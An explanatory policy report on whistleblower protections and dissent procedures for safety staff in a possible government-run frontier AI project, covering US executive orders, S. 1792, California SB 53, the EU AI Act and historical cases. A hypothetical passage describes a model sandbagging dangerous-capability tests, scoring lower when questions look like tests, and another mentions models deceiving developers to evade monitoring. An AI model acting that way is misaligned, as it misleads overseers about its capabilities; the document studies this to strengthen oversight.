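# Dissent protections and stop-work authority for safety staff in a government-run AI project

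## Why safety staff in a government-run AI project might not be heard

Dissent protections are rules that let employees object to a decision or report a danger without being punished. Stop-work authority goes further and gives workers the right to halt, without prior approval, an activity they believe is dangerous. Both have a long history in nuclear power and other hazardous work. In frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), the debate about them has mostly concerned private companies. The best-known demand, the 2024 "right to warn" letter, came from current and former employees of such companies.

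A government-run AI project would be a different workplace. The term covers any frontier AI effort that a state owns, directs or classifies, whether officials or contractors staff it. Its safety staff, the people who test models for dangerous behavior or work on preventing it, would need security clearances, sign secrecy agreements and answer to a chain of command. They would also be the people most worth hearing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the technical teams who work directly with the models will know of a new risk first, and that the leadership depends on them to pass it up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.)

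No public document shows that the United States had a government-run AI project as of December 2026. However, the federal government had taken several steps toward controlling frontier AI, and some of them already made test results classified.

### What such a project could look like

The simplest form of government-run project is an agency laboratory, where the government owns the site and employs the researchers as civil servants or military officers. American weapons science more commonly uses contractor-run laboratories, where the government owns the laboratory and sets its mission but a university or company employs the staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos this way during the Manhattan Project, and contractors still run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

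A government corporation would be slightly more separate from the ministries. The usual American example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company founded in 1933. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes advocates who want to use the authority as a precedent for public management of computing capacity, electricity, data, and AI models for national defense and code-breaking.

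A private company could keep its shareholders and managers while the state classified its work and took over the large decisions. One possible route is the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that it lets the executive compel companies to accept defense contracts and lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and services. By controlling the supply of computing power, the government could in effect prevent anyone outside its project from training a frontier model, without formally nationalizing any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

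Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses a much looser test. He counts equity stakes, procurement dependence, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that nationalization has already begun. This seems a fair description of where power is moving, but it is too broad for the question of dissent, because a 5 percent government stake in a company does not subject its evaluators to security clearance rules. Their position depends on whether the state can classify their findings or give orders to their managers.

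### How far the United States has gone

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, is the step that looks most like a state project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared computing platform that can support large-scale model training, and to use federal datasets to train "scientific foundation models", which are general models for fields such as materials science or biology. Classification rules apply to the platform, and outside collaborators must pass vetting. The Secretary must report every year on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships, but the required topics do not include dangerous model behavior or staff objections.

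Genesis is nonetheless a fairly dispersed science program. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in its first-year portfolio. (The administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", whatever the system's capability.) FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing and model access. The contributions of model access suggest that the Mission borrows frontier models from companies.

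Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

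Even so, the arrangement can keep test results from the people who built the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that officials will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", with no set timetable, and that a developer has little means of contesting a designation when the record is classified and the order defines no standard for designation. An engineer at a private company could therefore be barred from reading the details of the most important test of her own model.

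About two weeks after the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models by far less voluntary means. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. The administration then imposed export controls, and because Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users, it shut off public access to both models worldwide. The Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Late that month, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models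 to customers the White House had vetted.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new body under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was set up in October. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), called it a task force, which is accurate because its job is to coordinate and recommend, and nobody has described it as training models. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system through which AI laboratories give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*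 says the charter reportedly raises the question of a legal duty to notify.

Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The reporting duty he describes would fall on companies, so it wouldn't help an employee whose managers have decided there is no incident to report unless it also gave her a way to report on her own. The separate task force that the Justice Department announced on November 5 is meant to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

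### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Classification is the government's decision that disclosing certain information would harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three levels based on the expected harm: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Nuclear weapons information is covered separately by the Atomic Energy Act, under which it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it.

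A security clearance is the government's revocable permission to see classified information, and people without one cannot do jobs that require it. To see a particular secret, a clearance holder must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and must need the information for a specific task, a requirement called need-to-know. Especially sensitive programs add compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Two evaluators with the same Top Secret clearance, working on different models in the same building, may therefore not be allowed to discuss their work with each other.

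The reasons for this are sound. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, fit on portable storage devices, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* covers the arrest of an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, though he did not say that a state was behind it.

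Test results can be as sensitive as model weights. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies did not name the affected systems and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Withholding the names is sensible because a list would help attackers, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking the agencies' judgment.

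Obama's order barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment. That rule gives safety staff limited protection, because a finding that a model can do something dangerous will usually qualify for classification anyway. A manager who would rather not discuss the finding can then classify it on legitimate grounds.

### Two ways to lose a warning

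In the summer of 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, drafted a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues signed the July 17 version, which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless the United States had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

Szilard kept to official channels. He gave the petition to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, and Compton forwarded it to the Army officers in charge of the project. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, kept it until August 1, when it went to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany. The Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

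There is little reason to think that delivering the petition faster would have changed the decision, because a committee under Stimson had already recommended on June 1 that the United States use the bomb without warning. The petition also raised a moral and political objection, whereas an AI evaluator would more likely report a technical fault. Its route is still instructive, because everyone who handled it on its way up belonged to the organization whose plans it questioned, and nobody had a duty to deliver it by a given date. The signers had no lawful way around that organization because the bomb's existence was secret. Secrecy also weakened their argument, since scientists in Chicago knew little about military planning or diplomacy with Japan, and officials could always reply that the scientists lacked the full picture.

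The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* could at first reach the people they wanted to persuade. On the evening of January 27, 1986, staff of Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers about the next morning's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and cold made the rubber slow to spring into place. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. They expected the rings to be below 30°F by launch time.

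The Thiokol engineers' data were suggestive but inconsistent. The flight at 53°F had shown the worst leakage of hot gas past a seal, but a flight at 75°F had shown some too. NASA managers attacked the inconsistency, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's team then left the call to confer. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

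Lund and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, both told the presidential commission on the accident that the burden of proof had been reversed. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, with a handful of data points and no tests at the forecast temperature. This is a very effective way to overrule someone, because people can say that the objector hasn't proved the danger without having to say that the danger is acceptable.

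Two of the commission's other findings are relevant to a project with contractors and many layers of management. Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition, because managers at a middle level had rejected the warning and not passed it on.

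*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that experienced engineers and managers came to tolerate the risk gradually while following their procedures, and rejects the popular account of reckless managers who broke the rules. Heat damage to an O-ring first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any, but the flight had ended safely, so engineers and managers analyzed the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each such decision became the baseline for the next, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Even the engineers who objected in 1986 had accepted the earlier damage. A rule that punishes managers for bad faith would have applied to very little of this conduct.

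### Whether state control makes it worse

There is a reasonable case that state control would help. A private evaluator who asks for a halt is asking her employer to give up revenue and let a competitor overtake it. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, and a danger threshold that triggered a halt would apply to all frontier training in the country. The Anthropic episode of June 2026 also showed that a government can force a model off the market when its developer has refused. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) makes the broader political argument that oligarchs should not hold a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction.

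Opponents of government control, such as Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argue that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control, always in the name of safety or some other public good. This may be right as a general warning, but the objections that concern safety staff are narrower.

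One reason safety staff might not be heard is that a government project would still be in a race, against other countries rather than other companies. Jay Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development because other countries are pressing on. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* quotes him as saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." In a government project, that reasoning would reach a safety evaluator as an instruction from her own employer, and her request to stop would sound like a proposal to let China win. NASA had no shareholders, but the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident counted the agency's flight schedule among the pressures that led to it.

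Safety staff might also go unheard because there may be no independent authority to complain to. Kalash warns that a state cannot credibly act as shareholder, customer and regulator of the same company unless it firmly separates the roles, because an owner may become less willing to investigate. The conflict would be sharper in a project that the state ran outright. An employee of a private laboratory can report a danger to a government that has no stake in the product, or can resign and work for a rival. In a single national project, there is no rival to join, and the government both makes the product and controls the security clearance that the employee's whole career depends on.

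The promise of one threshold for everyone also looks weaker after June. According to Lau and colleagues, officials first told reporters that Anthropic could re-release its models only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, a standard that security experts thought might be impossible to meet. After two weeks of negotiation, the officials accepted less. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself." An authority that sets one threshold for everyone can also change it under pressure, unless the threshold is in writing and is applied by someone who isn't bound by the production schedule.

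State control probably removes one reason for ignoring a warning but adds a couple of others. It also makes each failure more serious, because fewer outsiders could notice what the project had missed.

The two kinds of failure could combine. Suppose a government-run project is partway through training a new model, and an evaluator is testing it for dangerous capabilities such as writing cyberattacks. The model's scores are reassuringly low, but it does much better on harmless problems of similar difficulty, and its scores drop further when the wording makes it obvious that the question is a test. She suspects that the model is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Her manager calls the pattern noise and orders training to continue, and the project classifies the results.

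An evaluator may suspect that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately failing tests to hide what it can do, while her manager thinks the scores are noise. The manager may be right, since small samples and odd wording often produce strange scores. But if the manager demands proof that the model is dangerous, the evaluator must get it from the same tests she believes the model is failing on purpose. The researcher best able to tell noise from sandbagging may work at a university and have no security clearance.

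## What the right-to-warn letter and the AI whistleblower bills would protect

Even if the evaluator is right about the model, her manager has probably broken no law. No federal statute requires a developer to stop training because test scores look odd, and whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Employees of private AI companies faced this gap first, and they and their allies in Congress proposed ways to close it. But they designed their proposals for private employers, and much of what they proposed doesn't work when the employer is the government.

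### The right-to-warn letter

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, even over publicly known facts. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the law that had allowed the company to propose them did not change.

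On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, endorsed it.

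The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and weaknesses of their systems that outsiders cannot see, and have only weak obligations to tell governments about it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements left employees free to complain only to the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help either, because they concern illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". They called on companies to commit to four principles:

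- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and would not punish critics by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
- Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
- Companies would let employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
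- Companies would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first. They said employees should be free to go to the public until then, which gives a company a good reason to build the process.

A government-run project could promise not to punish criticism that reveals no secrets, such as an evaluator calling the project reckless without giving details. Promising not to punish disclosures of confidential information would be much harder. A company owns its trade secrets and can forgive an employee who discloses them, but a project director cannot do the same for classified information, because some disclosures are crimes and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

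Anonymity would also be weaker, because a memo about one model's test results more or less identifies its writer when only a dozen people are approved for the compartment. The benefit an employer could threaten to take away would be the security clearance, which staff never gain a permanent right to keep.

### What S. 1792 covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would put part of the letter into federal law. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Senator Coons's office (2025) announced a companion House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both of California.

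Under the U.S. Senate's text, an employee could report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that could let a person, including a foreign entity, acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. Technology is "emerging" if it performs at or above the state of the art at the time. A report that a laboratory poorly protects its newest model would therefore qualify, but a report about a model three generations old probably would not.

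An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part addresses the 2024 letter's concern, because the employee need not point to a broken law. She must still point to a failure, so a danger that managers have only just learned about and are still investigating does not fit the wording very well.

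The bill makes it easier to report a possible theft than a possible accident. A lapse counts as a security vulnerability if it "could potentially" let someone take the model, and the employee does not have to show what the thief might do with it. An employee who reports an unlocked server room therefore has a simpler case than one who reports that a model may be deceiving its testers. A lapse that let a model copy itself out of the laboratory might not fit the definition, which requires that a "person" acquire the technology.

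Covered individuals under S. 1792 include current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is any person engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting commerce, who pays a covered individual for work, expressly including contractors and subcontractors. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends also protecting outside testers and auditors, including volunteers, because they are well placed to notice new risks. S. 1792 would do little for many of them, because volunteers have no paying employer and the developer whose model an auditor examines usually does not pay the auditor's salary.

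The bill would protect an employee who reports to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports within the company to a supervisor or anyone else the employee reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or act, as well as testimony and other help in official investigations. It would not protect disclosures to journalists, watchdog groups or outside scientists. It also would not create a dedicated office for reports, which LawAI had recommended partly because it could handle sensitive material securely.

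No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an arbitration clause could not delay them. Exit papers like OpenAI's therefore could not restrict protected reports. The ban on waivers would not help a former employee who criticized her company in a newspaper, because the bill gives her no right to do so.

### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffers retaliation must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She must sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years.

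These generous periods could mislead people, because an employee would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department before suing. Complaints would follow the procedure in a 2000 aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file, and S. 1792 sets no other deadline for that step. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the bill's time limit simply as six years, but an evaluator would be unwise to wait that long.

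The aviation procedure does help employees with proof. The employee has to show that her report contributed to the action taken against her. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This second step matters because employers can nearly always offer another motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

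An employee who wins would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would not get a reward for reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission does pay rewards, and Bullock and Arnold put the total paid since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion.

Nearly every step of this procedure would be harder in a classified project. The Labor Department would have to notify everyone named in the complaint, its investigators would need clearances to read the test results, and the government could ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret. S. 1792 has no rules for handling classified evidence. Reinstatement would also be of little use to someone who had lost her clearance.

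### Eighteen months in committee

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought S. 1792 looked as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had bipartisan support and little industry pushback. The Senate had sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 advocacy groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. The groups argued that insiders' past disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

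In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. The Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending, without naming anyone who had objected. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking a series of bills this way before the recess, including the Kids Online Safety Act. The failed attempt is therefore only weak evidence of organized opposition to S. 1792.

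The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. After that, someone would have to introduce a new one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. Half of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so a new version seems fairly likely. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the current proposals before enacting anything.

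### California, the European Union and the FRONTIER Act

California already has an AI whistleblower law, SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to LawAI, the original bill covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. For protection to apply, it required a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 but protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

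Those amendments left safety staff better protected than their colleagues. An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities fits the final definition almost perfectly, while a contractor or an infrastructure engineer who comes across the same evidence does not. The evaluator can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over her or the power to correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk".

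That risk must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI objected that a similar list in the original bill would probably not have protected, for example, an employee who reported a model that provides excellent guidance on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives.

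An employee can also report violations of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

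In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act, with effect from August 2, 2026. The Directive protects public and private workers, including contractors and volunteers, who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. It covers breaches of law, a limit that the 2024 letter criticized in existing whistleblower protections. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a violation. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025.

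The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026, would create national duties for frontier developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting safety incidents, and submitting to review by independent verification organizations, but not protecting employees. The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Depending on the wording, doing so could displace SB 53's protections without replacing them. Lau and colleagues say Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws, which would probably leave SB 53's whistleblower rules in place.

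### Whether any of them would bind a government-run project

S. 1792 would probably not bind a federal agency. Its definition of "employer" begins with "any person", and the Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government (*Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*, 2019). Congress can overcome that presumption by naming the government, as it did in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which defines "person" to include government agencies. In 2024 the Court allowed a borrower to sue the Agriculture Department under that Act. S. 1792 instead lists officers, contractors, companies and partnerships, and ends with "other individual or entity". Although an agency is an entity in ordinary speech, courts require much clearer language before they let people sue the United States for money.

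Civil servants have their own general whistleblower law, which S. 1792 would not amend. *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, announces a separate bill to extend protections to employees of government corporations, so staff on a project modeled on the Tennessee Valley Authority could start with less protection than civil servants.

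A university or company that ran a national laboratory under contract would be an employer under S. 1792, and its evaluators would be covered individuals. But the agency that owned the laboratory could still tell the contractor to take an evaluator off the project, or could withdraw her access to the site. The contractor would have to answer for any demotion that followed, but the agency that had demanded it probably would not.

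S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act". This restriction does little harm in an ordinary company, but it creates another problem in classified work. An evaluator on a classified project who sent test results to a regulator who lacked clearance would be breaking the law and would lose her protection. The ban on waivers would not help her, because it overrides contracts but not criminal law. She would be safest reporting to a cleared superior inside the project, who may already have heard the finding and rejected it.

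California could not fill the gap for federal employees, because the Supremacy Clause bars a state from regulating a federal agency unless Congress clearly consents. A state can usually apply a general law to federal contractors if the law does not single them out. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim workers' compensation. SB 53 covers frontier developers in general, so it should pass that test.

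A contractor might have other defenses against a state-law retaliation claim. In *Taylor v. Lockheed Martin* (2000), a California appeals court rejected such claims by a contractor's employee at Vandenberg Air Force Base because the base was a federal enclave. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company training a classified model for the Defense Department could try to rely on both provisions.

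The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems put on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", a state laboratory that also supplied its model to hospitals could not treat the whole effort as exempt. The Whistleblower Directive would then protect the laboratory's public employees, whereas S. 1792 would not protect US government employees. The Directive leaves national secrecy rules intact, however, so the problem of classified evidence would remain.

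| | S. 1792 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In Senate committee | In force | In force | In House committee, under revision |
| Who is covered | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Public and private workers, including contractors and volunteers | No employee protection reported |
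| What a report must concern | A security lapse, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Danger from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of the AI Act | None reported |
| Anonymous channel | None | Internal channel at large developers | AI Office's online tool | None reported |
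| Binds a US federal agency? | Probably not | No | No | No sign of it |
| Binds contractors? | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for federal work | Yes, outside exclusively military or security work | No whistleblower duty reported |
| Works for classified projects? | Only for lawful disclosures | Barely | Not for exclusively military or security systems | No provision reported |

Congress could fix the definition of "employer" in a future bill by adding the words "including any agency of the United States". Protecting classified reports would take more drafting, because the bill would also have to specify who may receive them and who may hear any resulting retaliation case.

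### How much danger an employee must show

S. 1792 contains both "reasonably believes" and "substantial and specific danger", though the phrases often appear as rival standards. "Reasonably believes" means that the employee may turn out to be wrong, as long as a sensible person with her knowledge could have thought the same. She must believe that the danger is "substantial and specific", meaning that it is serious and that she can describe it. The disagreement is over whether reasonable belief in a lesser or vaguer risk should be enough. The 2024 right-to-warn letter would have protected any "risk-related concerns".

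Existing laws mostly keep the demanding requirement of a "substantial and specific danger" but differ in how sure the employee must be. According to LawAI, Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses such a danger to employees, public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act instead requires a reasonable belief. LawAI considers a standard of this kind suitable for AI.

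There are good reasons to keep the standard narrow. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could acquire a competitor's secrets by hiring its employees. Publishing a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Bullock and Arnold accept that S. 1792 will probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms, "for better or worse". Model tests also constantly produce strange results, and if every report of one were protected, managers might hesitate to reassign anyone who had ever made such a report.

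Most of these arguments concern where the information goes, which a law can control. LawAI suggests that if companies worry about their trade secrets, the law could keep a broad definition of danger but protect only reports to a designated government office. This would suit a classified project particularly well, because a cleared office could receive a half-formed suspicion without exposing model weights or informing an enemy. The worry about managers would remain, but the law forbids only punishment for the report, so a manager with another good reason to reassign someone can still do so.

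The narrow standard also poorly fits the evidence AI testing produces. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered the same phrase in the case of a police chief who had told a newspaper that staff shortages endangered the public. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Warnings about a frontier model tend to make a strong case that the harm would be serious but a weak case that it is likely or near, so a court could easily call them speculative.

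A clear rule about testing would probably help safety staff more than a looser definition of danger. S. 1792 protects reports of any violation of a federal regulation, without requiring proof of danger. If a binding regulation required the project to investigate signs of sandbagging before training continued, an evaluator would only have to reasonably believe that the project had skipped the investigation to be protected. Voluntary arrangements like those in the executive order of June 2, 2026, create no such duty.

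If S. 1792 had passed and the evaluator worked for a contractor, the contractor could not lawfully demote her for telling her manager's superior about the suspected sandbagging, provided she reasonably believed the project was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The contractor's lawyers would argue that low scores on a dangerous-capability test are evidence of safety. If she worked directly for the agency, the bill would probably not help her. It would not protect her in either job for consulting an outside researcher who had no clearance.

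## Technical dissent procedures and independent reporting lines

Protecting staff from punishment does not require anyone to respond to their concerns. Even under S. 1792, a contractor could keep the evaluator in her job at the same salary, acknowledge her memo about sandbagging, and continue training. To change the decision, she would need a procedure that requires someone other than her manager to examine the evidence and reply.

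US agencies have mostly relied on two arrangements. In a differing professional opinion process, an employee files a formal technical disagreement, which the agency must review and answer in writing. An independent reporting line lets safety staff raise concerns with a decision-maker without going through the managers responsible for schedule and output.

### Recording dissent and resolving it

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, to let diplomats send disagreements with foreign policy directly to the department's leaders. The Secretary of State's policy planning staff receives each message, and the department's rules require a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. But no panel investigates whether the dissenters are right, and a reply can satisfy the rules by restating existing policy.

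On July 13, 2021, about two dozen officials at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied. Kabul fell on August 15. Unlike Szilard's petition in 1945, the warning reached the right person, so the channel worked as designed. But it didn't require Blinken to have anyone test the embassy's forecast against the assumptions behind the withdrawal plan.

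*Stifling Dissent*, published in 2020 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes an earlier failure in the war in Afghanistan. Top diplomats and military officers had told an independent government office that they profoundly doubted the war's goals and the chances of winning. Nobody running the war had to respond to these doubts, and the public learned of the interviews only when the Washington Post published them in December 2019.

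Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent from those that try to resolve it, and recommends that a centralized AI project build the second kind. She observes that agencies tend to use resolution procedures where the disagreements are technical. This makes sense because another test can often settle a technical dispute, but not a policy question such as whether a war is worth fighting.

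### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a dissent

She finds the most instructive model at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. NRC (2023) set out the full process for differing professional opinions in an internal directive. Contractors and employees, including managers, can file one, but the five commissioners and a few appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs cannot.

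The dissent must concern an established position, meaning one the agency has adopted in a signed and dated document. For drafts, staff use a related procedure called non-concurrence, in which a reviewer refuses to sign off and explains why. Allegations of fraud or reprisal go to the inspector general. The agency will reconsider an issue it has already reviewed only if the submitter has significant new information.

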